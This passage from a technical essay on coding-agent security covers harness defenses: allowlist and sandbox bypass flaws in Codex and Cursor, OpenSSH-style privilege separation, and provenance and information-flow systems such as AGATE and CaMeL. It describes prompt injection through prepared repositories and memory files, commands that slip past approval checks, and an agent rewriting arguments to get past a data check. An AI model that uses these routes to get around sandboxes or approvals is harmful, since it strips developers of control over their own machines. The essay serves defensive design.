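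A simpler check would compare the project at the time of approval with the project when the command runs, and require new approval if a relevant script had changed. It would have missed every failure in Wang's experiments, because the hooks and scripts were there from the start. But it could have caught Alder's faulty cleanup step if the developer had given a standing approval for the build before the agent edited the build script.

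Rechecking works better when the requested operation itself changes after approval. Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026), which Wang discusses, tested this in four products for coordinating agents. Comparing the complete operation with the approved one just before execution blocked the tested attack in three of them, one of which used a wrapper that Kumar added.

### Commands trusted by name

In Wang's experiments, the user had approved something, but harnesses also run some commands without asking, because constant prompts would make an agent tedious to use. A list of these commands is called an *allowlist*. If the harness wrongly treats a command as safe, the user gets no chance to refuse it. Codex and Cursor both had flaws of this kind.

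| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Git allowlist (no CVE) | Command line before 0.95.0 | 0.95.0 | 8.6 |
| Codex, CVE-2026-19591 | Command line 0.72.0 to 0.130.0; earlier desktop builds | Command line 0.131.0, macOS app 26.519.22136 and Windows app 26.519.21041 | 8.8 |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Before 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

Codex had a built-in list of Git commands that normally only display information, and it ran them without an approval prompt or a sandbox. According to Mend.io's database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex matched these commands by name and ignored their arguments. With certain arguments, the same commands can write files or start other programs. The fix made Codex inspect the arguments and request approval for any use that does more than read.

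Fogel (2026) concludes in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* that "Commands aren't inherently safe or dangerous; invocations are." Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and OpenAI released the fix on 4 February. Bugcrowd, which screened the report, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. OpenAI accepted the report and paid a bounty that Mend.io describes as high-severity, but the flaw has no CVE.

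Checking arguments helps only if the harness interprets them correctly. According to OpenAI's entry in the CVE Program's catalog (2026), Codex's safety check read one piece of PowerShell syntax differently from PowerShell, so Codex could classify a Git command that writes files as safe and run it without approval. Versions 0.95.0 to 0.130.0 had the fix for the allowlist but still contained this flaw. Compass Security found it for the hacking contest Pwn2Own, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives 2 June as the date it was reported to OpenAI.

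The attack required Codex to follow instructions in a repository an attacker had prepared. On macOS and Linux, it also required PowerShell, which users have to install separately. Unlike the allowlist flaw, this one left the file sandbox on, and the default sandbox on those two systems could block writes outside the permitted folders. If a write reached Codex's settings, a later session could start an attacker's tool server with the user's full authority. Codex would then be a delayed confused deputy, acting on settings that its own agent had written.

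CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) records that Cursor's agent could run certain commands built into the shell without approval, even if they were not on the user's allowlist. Some built-in commands change *environment variables*, which are settings that other programs inherit when they start. An attacker who misled the agent into running these commands could change how commands the user trusted would behave.

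In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) notes that users saw only the final command, which looked harmless. In Wang's terms, *c* stayed the same while σ changed. Comparing the environment before and after might have revealed the problem, but reading the final command's arguments more carefully would not have. Lisichkin reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor called it a "systemic issue" the next month. In January 2026, Cursor released a fix that requires approval for any command its parser cannot classify.

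Anthropic documents similar precautions in Claude Code, which asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command or when a command changes certain shell variables. It also asks before running Git in a different folder, because that folder's hooks might run. Even so, Anthropic warns that a rule about a command's text is not a security boundary around the program.

Lisichkin would go further and abandon allowlists in favor of isolation. Cursor has kept its allowlist, though its *LLM safety and controls* describes it as "best-effort, not a security boundary." Since version 3.6, Cursor's default mode runs allowlisted calls, sandboxes other shell commands when it can, and sends the rest to a classifier model that checks whether they are safe and match what the user wants. A commit like the one in the Alder project could pass all of these checks unless one of them also examined the hook.

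## Limiting what the agent can write and what its helpers can do

An approval check fails when a program with more authority acts on something the check did not examine. Another approach is to give each program less authority, which limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. *Privilege separation* splits a program so that the part handling untrusted input has little authority and must request any action that needs more from a small trusted part.

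### How OpenSSH divided its server

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needs administrator rights for a few jobs, such as checking passwords, but the process that handled each connection formerly kept those rights the whole time. A programming error anywhere in that process could give a stranger control of the machine, sometimes before they had logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the process in two, as they describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003).

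The *monitor* keeps the administrator rights, while the *worker* interprets everything that arrives over the network. Until the user logs in, the worker runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder, in which it can't create files. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request before acting.

The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and the list changes as the login proceeds. At first the worker may request encryption parameters and a signature that proves the server's identity, once each. Next it may check whether a user name is valid, and it may submit a password only after that. If the worker requests anything else, the monitor shuts down. The worker never receives the server's private key, because the monitor signs on its behalf and returns only the signature.

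After the login, the monitor starts a new worker with that user's ordinary rights. The new worker needs some of the old one's data, including its encryption state. The old worker packs up much of this data and the new worker unpacks it, so corrupted contents can't harm the monitor as they pass through it.

Privilege separation altered about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Afterward, two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Provos and colleagues found that privilege separation would have contained the damage from five known flaws. One of the flaws was in a compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have caught it. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

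Even with the split, an attacker who controls the worker can try to exhaust the machine's resources, connect to other services on it, or send the monitor malformed requests. The monitor's interface therefore needs especially careful review.

### The same division in a harness

| OpenSSH | Agent harness |
|---|---|
| Data from the network | Web pages, issues and project files that the agent reads |
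| Worker | The agent's tools and commands, and any helper that interprets files the agent wrote |
| Monitor | A small program outside the sandbox that holds credentials, settings and logs |
| Permitted requests | Specific operations, such as committing a list of files |

The monitor should hold the credentials and use them on the agent's behalf. Claude Code offers a version of this called masking. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command gets a placeholder instead of the real password or token, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real one in requests to hosts the user has allowed. Masking is optional, and by default sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including credential files. Masking also doesn't limit how often the agent uses a credential, whereas OpenSSH's monitor gives the worker one signature before login.

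The monitor should also read the permission settings and standing approvals from a location the agent can't write to. A sandbox alone can't replace the monitor here. Provos and colleagues point out that the operating system doesn't track whether a user has logged in, so it has to allow everything a logged-in user might do. Similarly, it doesn't track whether a developer has approved a particular commit.

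Logs belong with the monitor because an agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can send records of approvals and tool results to an outside collector, but this is off by default. The records cover only Codex's own events, so they would not show what an editor later did with a file.

The monitor could be a hook that inspects tool calls, but OpenAI's *Hooks* describes such a hook as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, because it misses some shell calls and the agent can often do the same work through another tool.

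Before login, OpenSSH's worker can't leave files for other programs to read, so it has to go through the monitor to get anything privileged done. An agent, however, has to write files, and the editor, Git and the terminal read them without going through the monitor. A harness therefore has to control the workspace as well as the agent's requests, and vendors have tried four ways of doing so.

### Making sensitive paths read-only

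The simplest design lets the agent write to the workspace except for certain files and folders. This prevents attacks that depend on the agent being able to write to them.

Codex protects Git's folder, its agent-settings folders and everything inside them. If Git's folder is a pointer to another location, Codex protects that location too. Cursor's *Run modes* lists as protected Git's settings and hooks, the editor's settings folder and Cursor's own sensitive configuration. Claude Code's list also includes shell profiles, tool-server lists, and files that would make Git treat the whole workspace as a repository's metadata folder. On Linux, its sandbox deletes some of those files if they appear while a command is running. None of the three vendors lists ordinary build scripts.

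Protecting files can block normal work. Codex's default sandbox blocks commits because they write to Git's folder. In Claude Code, merging or switching branches fails if Git has to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. If the developer accepts, the command can finish, but the protection is lost, at least for that command.

The harness also has to enforce the list on every operating system. Aikido (2026) reports that Codex versions 0.1.0 to 0.80.0 did not apply read-only protection to some sensitive paths, including Git's folder, under the Linux sandbox. An agent could have changed settings or hooks in that folder that Git would later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.81.0, and Aikido rates the risk as low.

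Aikido attributes the flaw to the sandbox applying its restrictions in the wrong order. A message from Codex's development history, *if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, suggests that the developers knew of a broader gap. When they added a folder to the list of protected paths, they noted that the protection worked only on macOS and that they planned to extend it. Until then, the same list protected Linux users less than Mac users. Their test confirmed that forbidden writes failed, but it ran only against the macOS sandbox.

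### Keeping policy outside the workspace

A harness can also take its rules from *managed settings*, which an administrator supplies from outside the project. The agent may still be able to edit a settings file in the workspace, but the harness doesn't rely on that file for the managed rules. An attack on those rules through the file therefore no longer meets the condition that a stronger component reads the object.

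OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Requirements can restrict the sandbox modes, approval rules and tool servers available in Codex. They can also make Codex ignore all hooks except the administrator's, though the administrator has to install the hook scripts separately. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses requirements to keep its own Codex sessions inside the sandbox.

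Claude Code also gives managed settings the highest priority. When an administrator sets an on-or-off value, Claude Code ignores any other value for that setting. But when the administrator sets a list, such as the folders a command may read, Claude Code normally adds entries from other settings files. A developer can therefore widen the policy unless the administrator also locks the list.

Storing a rule outside the workspace doesn't help if project settings can override it. Claude Code users can forbid the agent, in their own settings file, from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override this.

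Both products can download managed settings from the vendor's servers. If the download fails and there is no usable saved copy, both start without those settings by default. Administrators can instead block Claude Code from starting when the download fails, but then a network failure can stop everyone from using it.

Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes these downloaded settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user on an unmanaged computer can bypass them without administrator rights. An unsandboxed agent running under that user's account could presumably do the same. Anthropic recommends settings files that the operating system stops the user from changing, but these require an organization that manages its developers' computers. A developer working alone can get part of the benefit by keeping policy in their home folder and using a sandbox that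 blocks writes there, as Alder does with standing approvals.

### Running helpers under the agent's limits

If a hook has no more authority than the agent, the agent gains nothing by changing it. Running helpers in the agent's sandbox ensures that the component reading a file has no more authority than the agent that wrote it. Cohen and colleagues recommend this where possible.

If helpers run under the same limits as the agent, nobody has to list every dangerous file. An altered Python interpreter, for example, would face the same limits whether the agent or an editor extension started it. OpenSSH's monitor similarly leaves the worker's packed data for a less privileged process to interpret.

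Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover helpers. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes a separate *sandbox runtime*, still a research preview, that runs the whole Claude Code process, along with its file tools, hooks and tool servers, under the same kind of isolation. An editor that the developer starts separately stays outside, so its extensions keep their full authority.

Helpers often have more authority because they need it. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, most database drivers can't connect, even to a host the user has allowed. A tool server that queries the project's database would probably have the same problem in the runtime. Users can exempt particular commands from the built-in sandbox, but Anthropic warns that an exempt command runs with the user's full access. If the command acts on a file in the workspace, the agent may be able to write that file first.

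Putting the whole harness in one sandbox also removes some of the privilege separation. Claude Code must write to its own configuration folder, so the user has to allow writes there but block them for the files that define hooks, permissions and tool servers.

The runtime has a documented gap on Linux. It selects the paths to protect only at launch, so its built-in protections don't cover a repository that the session creates or downloads later. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything an unattended session created.

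Codex instead relies on the user to review hooks. When the user approves a hook's definition, Codex stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from that version. If the definition changes, the hash no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. The hook keeps its authority, but a person has to accept each new version, which addresses the condition that the component ignores where the object came from. The protection depends on the person reading what they accept.

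### Moving the agent behind a broker

The most thorough way to separate the agent is to run it under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. A *broker*, a program that accepts a limited set of requests, then does what the agent needs done outside that environment.

On Windows, Codex's stronger sandbox mode can run commands under dedicated accounts with fewer rights than the developer's. According to OpenAI, it combines these accounts with file permissions and firewall rules. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it has its own kernel. Docker's sandbox product also gives each virtual machine its own container daemon, so an agent can run a test database without contacting the developer's daemon.

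The effect on workspace files depends on how they return to the host. All four conditions can still hold with Docker's default shared folder. If the agent works on a private copy, the condition that a stronger component reads the object doesn't hold until the developer imports the agent's changes.

Claude Code's cloud sessions use a proxy outside the virtual machine as a credential broker. The proxy keeps the user's GitHub token and gives the session a more limited credential for repository access. Codex's cloud version makes configured secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts.

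The separation requires extra setup and makes it less convenient for developers to access their own tools. Developers may also weaken it to get things running. For example, Codex's Linux sandbox can't start in some containers, and OpenAI suggests turning it off there and relying on the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

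A broker that accepts every request provides little protection. The Docker daemon becomes such a broker if a sandbox gives the agent access to the Docker socket, as AI-Jail once did by default.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower broker. The system had one agent that gathered information, another that reviewed each proposed action, and a component that carried out approved actions on an email database. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe. One attack replaced the reviewer with a compromised routine that forged approvals.

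Without a further check, every unsafe action ran. The researchers then made the final component require a signed approval and check the action against a separate policy. With both checks in place, all the legitimate tasks went through and no unsafe action ran, even though the reviewer was still compromised. When the attacker also had the signing key, the policy still stopped every unsafe action on its own, but requiring signatures alone stopped none. A broker therefore has to check whether an action is allowed, even if the request carries a valid signature.

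The experiment provides less evidence about how hard it is to write such a policy. The policy covered 13 kinds of action and agreed with the researchers' safety labels on all 60 tasks, so a program that applied it correctly was bound to block the unsafe ones. The comparison of signatures and policy also came from a single run of the tasks. In a coding harness, similar rules could cover pushing a branch or publishing a package, but they couldn't list every acceptable change to a program.

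### What is on by default

| Product | On by default | Optional, or not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Sandbox for local commands; no network access; protected paths; review of new and changed hooks | Managed requirements; log export |
| Claude Code | Permission checks | Sandbox and its protected paths; managed settings; isolation for hooks and tool servers |
| Cursor | Sandbox for terminal commands; no network access; protected paths | Allowlisted commands skip the sandbox |
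| Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust | Trust question for a new folder; Restricted Mode if the answer is no | Most restrictions end once the user trusts the folder |

These defaults have exceptions. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, and its full-access mode turns the sandbox off. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox even when the user has turned it on, unless the user has told Claude Code to exit instead. Its sandbox isn't available on native Windows. Cursor normally asks before the agent changes configuration files, but it warns that if auto-reload is on, other changes may execute before the developer can review them.

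Workspace Trust, which is on by default according to How-To Geek, works differently from the three sandboxes. Its Restricted Mode also limits agents, so a developer who wants the agent's full features has to trust the folder. Trusting it removes most of the protection before the agent writes anything.

A developer who uses two agents on one project has to check the settings for both. Visual Studio Code warns against assuming that a setting for one harness protects another.

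### Changes to the example harness

Each design changes different cells in Alder's privilege table.

| Design | Row and column | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only paths | Agent's file tools and shell commands: can write | Workspace | Workspace, except settings, hook definitions, the instruction file and Git's metadata |
| Managed settings | Alder's hooks: can execute | Any command in a hook definition | Only commands the administrator has defined |
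| Helpers under the agent's limits | Alder's hooks: authority | Developer's account | Developer's account, within the sandbox |
| Helpers under the agent's limits | Alder's hooks: can write | All the developer's files | Workspace and a temporary folder |
| Helpers under the agent's limits | Local tool server: can write | The developer's files and the service's data | Workspace and the service's data |
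| Virtual machine with a private copy | Agent's file tools and shell commands: can write | Workspace | A copy of the workspace |
| Virtual machine with its own daemon | Container daemon available to the agent: can write | Whole laptop | Virtual machine only |

The temporary folder for shell commands stays writable throughout. Git's hooks also keep their old entries when the developer runs Git from an ordinary terminal, because Alder's settings and sandbox don't apply there.

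The editor and the continuous-integration runner keep all their authority under every design in the table. The read-only paths and the private copy reduce what the agent can pass to them, but imported or pushed changes still reach them.

These measures would not by themselves stop the faulty cleanup step in the build script. The script isn't on the read-only list, and managed settings don't control its contents. Limiting Alder's helpers doesn't restrict what the developer runs in their own terminal. A virtual machine would protect the laptop at first, but the step would delete the same files once the developer imported the change and ran the build on the laptop. To prevent this, the developer would have to notice the step during the import or keep running the build in the virtual machine.

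### Agents that need to edit build files

One objection is that a useful agent has to edit these files. Adding a library changes the build settings, and a developer may ask for a new Git hook or a repair to the release pipeline. If the agent can't make these changes, the developer has to make them by hand or turn off the protection.

The Visual Studio Code team member quoted by Visual Studio Magazine made the related point that someone who trusts a malicious workspace remains exposed even if tasks never start automatically. On this view, protecting a few files inconveniences users while leaving many other ways to run code.

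The objection is weakest for hooks and Git's settings, because most tasks don't involve them. Zed, a code editor that sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, lets the agent ask for extra permissions and give a reason, but it can't ask for write access to Git's folder, because hooks there run outside the sandbox. Developers rarely want a new hook, and when they do, the agent can still write it as an ordinary file for them to read and install, which takes them a minute or so.

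Turning off automatic tasks also helps somewhat, though it doesn't make a malicious project safe. A task that starts when a folder opens runs before the developer can look at it. With automatic tasks off, the developer chooses when to run the task and can look at it first, though they may still run it without knowing what it contains.

The objection is much stronger for build files. Agents change them often, and developers who were prompted for every edit would soon approve without reading. It is better to let the agent edit build files freely and run the build inside the sandbox, where a bad step can damage only what the agent could already change. The developer then needs to review the build files when they leave the sandbox, before a terminal or release job runs them with more authority.

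That review is manageable after a small repair like the one to the date parser. But after a long session, the agent may have changed dozens of build files, some of which the developer also edited. Alder could highlight the agent's changes only if it had kept a record of who wrote what.

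## Carrying authority and origin along with data

A record of who or what produced a piece of data, known as its *provenance*, can speed up a review. If a file, message or request carries this record, the program that receives it can also take its source into account. The record can include the item's authority, meaning which actions it is allowed to cause.

A harness that protects specific file locations has to list every file that some program might execute. Tracking where data came from removes the need for this list, but every program that writes data must then record its origin, and every privileged program must check that record before acting. In Rajani and colleagues' small programming language, provenance tracking blocked some harmless programs as well as the attacks, and systems built for agents face the same tradeoff.

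### One settings file, with and without a record

Suppose the Alder agent reads a web page about date formats, repairs the parser, and adds a hook in Alder's project settings to tidy the code after each edit. Without a record of the hook's origin, Alder's hook runner finds a valid definition in the usual file and runs the command with the developer's full authority, just as it would if the developer had written the hook.

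Now suppose Alder creates a record whenever the agent saves a file and keeps it outside the workspace:

| Field | Entry for the settings file |
|---|---|
| Version | A fingerprint of the saved contents |
| Writer | The agent, in this session |
| Earlier sources | The developer's request, the project's files and the web page |
| Authority | May start programs inside the agent's sandbox |

Before running the hook, the hook runner computes the file's current fingerprint and looks for a matching record. If it finds one, it runs the command inside the sandbox, where the command has enough access to tidy code. If the developer reviews the hook and accepts it, Alder adds that approval to the record for this version only. If no record matches, the hook runner treats the file's origin as unknown and asks the developer.

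The component now takes account of who wrote the file, so the last of the four conditions for a delayed confused deputy no longer holds. This works only if the agent can't edit the records and the list of sources includes every source that might have influenced the file. Alder can't determine whether the web page influenced the hook, so it lists everything the model had read.

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes a similar lookup for files that a later agent reads. Its system finds the record for the file's current version and adds the original task and supporting evidence to the agent's context. A separate review advises the agent before it acts, but the agent may proceed even if advised to hold. Alder's hook runner is ordinary code, so it can apply a firm rule.

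### How AGATE checks a tool call

AGATE, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, records both origin and authority. It uses fixed rules, with no language model, to check each tool call just before the harness runs it.

AGATE labels each item of material with one of three origins. *Domain* material comes from sources the operator has declared, and *session-external* material enters through any other registered channel, including files that existed before the session. *Agent-written* material includes generated files and any writes that AGATE observes. For each item, AGATE stores the path and fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text. When a call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with these records and applies the operator's rules for that source and destination.

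Authority comes from the operator's declarations or from an approval event in the harness itself, so a document's claim that the user has approved something has no effect. Like the Approval Token, an AGATE approval covers one session and one exact set of arguments. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

AGATE also saves an agent's changes to protected memory files as drafts, and the operator decides whether to make them final. This covers only changes made through the supported file-writing tools, so a shell command could bypass it.

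### What Zhang and colleagues found

Zhang and colleagues connected AGATE to three harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw. In the tests, AGATE could block calls in DeepSeek Harness but only recorded its findings in the other two. The main study used invented data and simulated business tools. It ran 63 attack scenarios twice on each of two harnesses, for a total of 252 runs.

Twelve scenarios involved actions such as refunds and email deletions. Zhang and colleagues later ran these scenarios in DeepSeek Harness with three lists of permitted tools.

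| Tools the operator permitted | Denials for lack of authority | Denials because of data or paths |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needed | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

These are counts of denials, and one scenario can produce several, so they do not show how many attacks AGATE stopped. In one scenario, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had approved all future refunds. AGATE denied the refund for lack of authority when no tools were permitted, but when the refund tool was permitted in advance, only the data check could have stopped the refund.

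The data check can fail when an agent rewrites what it copied. In an email scenario, AGATE denied one call because its contents matched an untrusted source. The agent then changed the arguments, and its next call reached the simulated permanent-deletion tool.

False alarms were common. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios produced at least one denial, for eight denials in all. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, and two from matching a file's name alone. The eighth correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of these denials kept the agent from finishing its task. They had already removed four other false alarms by no longer checking the descriptions that accompany shell commands.

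Some effects escape AGATE altogether. In one OpenClaw deployment, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the records contained no corresponding event. Zhang and colleagues warn that an action can bypass the checks without leaving any sign that something is missing.

The Alder hook would probably get past AGATE too. AGATE would treat the agent's edit as ordinary work in the workspace unless the operator had protected the settings file. The hook runner would later start the command without a tool call from the model, so AGATE would have nothing to check. AGATE's record of the edit would help only if the hook runner checked it.

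The experiments also do not show how much the origin records contribute, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the full system with one that checked only authority or one that only looked for known dangerous commands.

### CaMeL's separation of plans from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model extracts information from untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

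Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time. The plan is to read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. A hostile chat message can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads it, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. The tags are called *capabilities*, but they describe data and are not unforgeable references in Hardy's sense. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy can check the tags and refuse an address that came from the channel.

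This design suits tasks that a model can plan in advance, but the Alder agent has to read the failing test before it knows what to change, and the test output is untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with branches for many possible situations, and the system retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a branch but can mislead the agent into taking the wrong one, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

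CaMeL's policies also examine only one call at a time. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before anything runs, so it can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval.

### The cost of CaMeL's policies

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a set of banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts with one model and 34 with the other when its policies were off, and 18 with each when they were on. The policies blocked the attack in every attacked run that finished.

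Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is below some amount. If the program skips the change, CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is at least that amount.

Their own system tracks such cases, and its guarantees have computer-checked proofs. It also lets a plan explicitly *endorse* untrusted data, so that the user can have the agent act on a document. With endorsement, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The system had tracked where the instructions came from, but the user had told the agent to follow them. Forbidding endorsement blocked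 the attack but also prevented legitimate tasks of the same kind.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related design, FIDES, which labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Microsoft announced an experimental version for its Agent Framework in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). Once an agent reads a stranger's bug report, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the framework can block it from writing to the project. A similar rule on the shell tool could have stopped Cline's triage agent from running a stranger's commands, if the issue title had been labeled untrusted.

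GitHub Copilot's command-line agent also has experimental support for information-flow control. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, this support applies policies to selected GitHub tools and does not yet cover all tools or other MCP servers.

### Permission to call a tool and permission to act

Knowing a value's origin doesn't determine whether the agent may act on it. Mellafe Zuvic's study, which found no default check on argument values in three agent frameworks, also tested the consequences. LangChain's normal process carried out a prepared model output that redirected a simulated shop's payments to an attacker's account, and a companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex. Stripe's toolkit can restrict which actions an agent may take, but its public code passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies. The study did not examine Stripe's remote server or test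 any live service.

A refund involves at least three separate questions:

| Question | What can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent use this tool? | The list of tools it receives | The refund tool is on the list |
| Does the call have the right format? | The tool's description of its arguments | The amount is a number |
| May this person have this done to this resource? | A rule about the actual values and who is asking | The order belongs to the customer, and the money returns to the card they used |

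The frameworks left the third question to the application's developer. Leaving it to the model would be risky. In separate tests, inexpensive models attempted an unauthorized call 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for leading models, though some leading models did much worse than 19%.

Mellafe Zuvic built a control called ScopeGate that checks the actual values in a call against approved lists and spending limits. The operator writes these rules, and model output may not change them. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could see why earlier calls had failed. It allowed all 10 harmless calls. Simple checks can still contain mistakes, and an earlier version of ScopeGate accepted an amount that was not a valid number.

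ScopeGate's published procedure doesn't check who made a request, so if two customers' accounts are both on the approved list, it needs another rule to stop one customer's request from affecting the other's account. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes a related limit of MCP's sign-in system, which can establish that a user may use a server but not whether a particular operation should reach a particular file. Semgrep proposes that agents request a capability for each task, such as permission to read one folder for a few minutes.

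In the Alder example, the agent is allowed to use the file tool, and the settings file is in the workspace. Neither fact authorizes the agent to choose a command that the hook runner will run as the developer.

### Files with more than one author

If the developer corrects a typo in the settings file after the agent has added its hook, the file's fingerprint changes and the agent's record no longer matches. If Alder attributes the new version to the developer, the agent's hook gains the developer's authority, but if Alder attributes it to the agent, the developer's own settings lose that authority.

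Separate records for each setting would solve much of this problem. They would help less with source code, where the agent and the developer may both have changed the same line.

When a program takes a file's fingerprint also matters. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that marks each file as current, stale or unverified. The assistant sometimes takes a fingerprint only after a helper agent has finished. A later match then proves only that the file has not changed since that moment, so an earlier change by someone else would go unnoticed.

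### Compilers and package managers

A compiler combines many source files into one program. If one of them is labeled "agent-written", a cautious system labels the whole program the same way. Everything built with the repaired date parser would get that label, and the developer would soon see it on almost every program they ran. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion*.

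Package managers make origin harder to describe because the agent chooses a library, a stranger wrote it, and a registry delivers it. A single label loses most of that information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from an authenticated maintainer could justify a narrower label. Cline's trusted publishing had supplied a similar kind of record.

Harnesses often can't track data through an approved command, because one command may start many programs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moved the tracking into the operating system's kernel, which can monitor each program as it reads and writes files. Of 190 recorded sequences of coding work used to test it, 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected the violation and brought the agent back into compliance in 86 of those 114, compared with 41 for a version of FIDES that monitored only tool calls. The difference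 was largest when the forbidden action was inside a script or another file. ActPlane slowed agent work by 1.9% and large software builds by up to 8.4%.

ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, mostly because a model had translated a written rule too broadly. Its enforcement covers the agent's processes and any they start, but would not cover an editor that the developer opened separately.

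One way to limit the spread of labels is to divide the work among more agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of more than 9,000 tasks in which this reduced the spread but created more connections to monitor. Labels spread even when agents communicated only where the task required it.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read untrusted material in a temporary branch. The harness discards the branch after it returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. When a check fails, APPA also tells the agent which permitted steps could resolve the problem. On a set of business tasks, one model completed 88% with APPA, 56.5% without the branches, and 35% without the suggested steps. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across two benchmarks.

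A malicious page can still make the branch return a false number, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer. APPA's fixed formats also exclude free text. A coding agent mainly produces text that someone will run, so this method could protect the agent's research better than the code it writes.

### Tools that lose labels

Compaction summaries and saved memories can lose the record of where their content came from. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies the same problem wherever a model paraphrases or combines its inputs. Distrusting everything derived from an untrusted source would be safer but could prevent much useful work.

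Ordinary tools can lose labels too. Microsoft's framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the programmer forgot to label it. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation and has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted. It also offers a gateway that adds labels for MCP servers that don't provide their own. Kravchenko and colleagues give unlabeled results an unknown origin, and APPA blocks any sensitive action that depends on such a result until an approved procedure establishes the result's label.

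### People who approve everything

Most of these systems let a person override a refusal. Microsoft argues that frequent approvals make people less vigilant, and that labels can reduce the number of prompts by identifying which actions need a decision. The approval prompt can also show where untrusted data came from or who would receive private data. The current prompt in Agent Framework names the tool and the label that caused the block but doesn't explain the full history behind it.

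In the Alder example, a developer who accepts every hook still gives the agent their full authority, one hook at a time. The record would help them find the harmful hook afterward. APPA limits the damage by applying each approval to one exact call and by having the operator set in advance what an approver may permit. For example, a company could let its developers approve changes to a project but not the release of a package.

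That second limit requires the operator and the approver to be different people. Zhang and colleagues point out that this separation disappears when one person has both roles, as on Alder's laptop.
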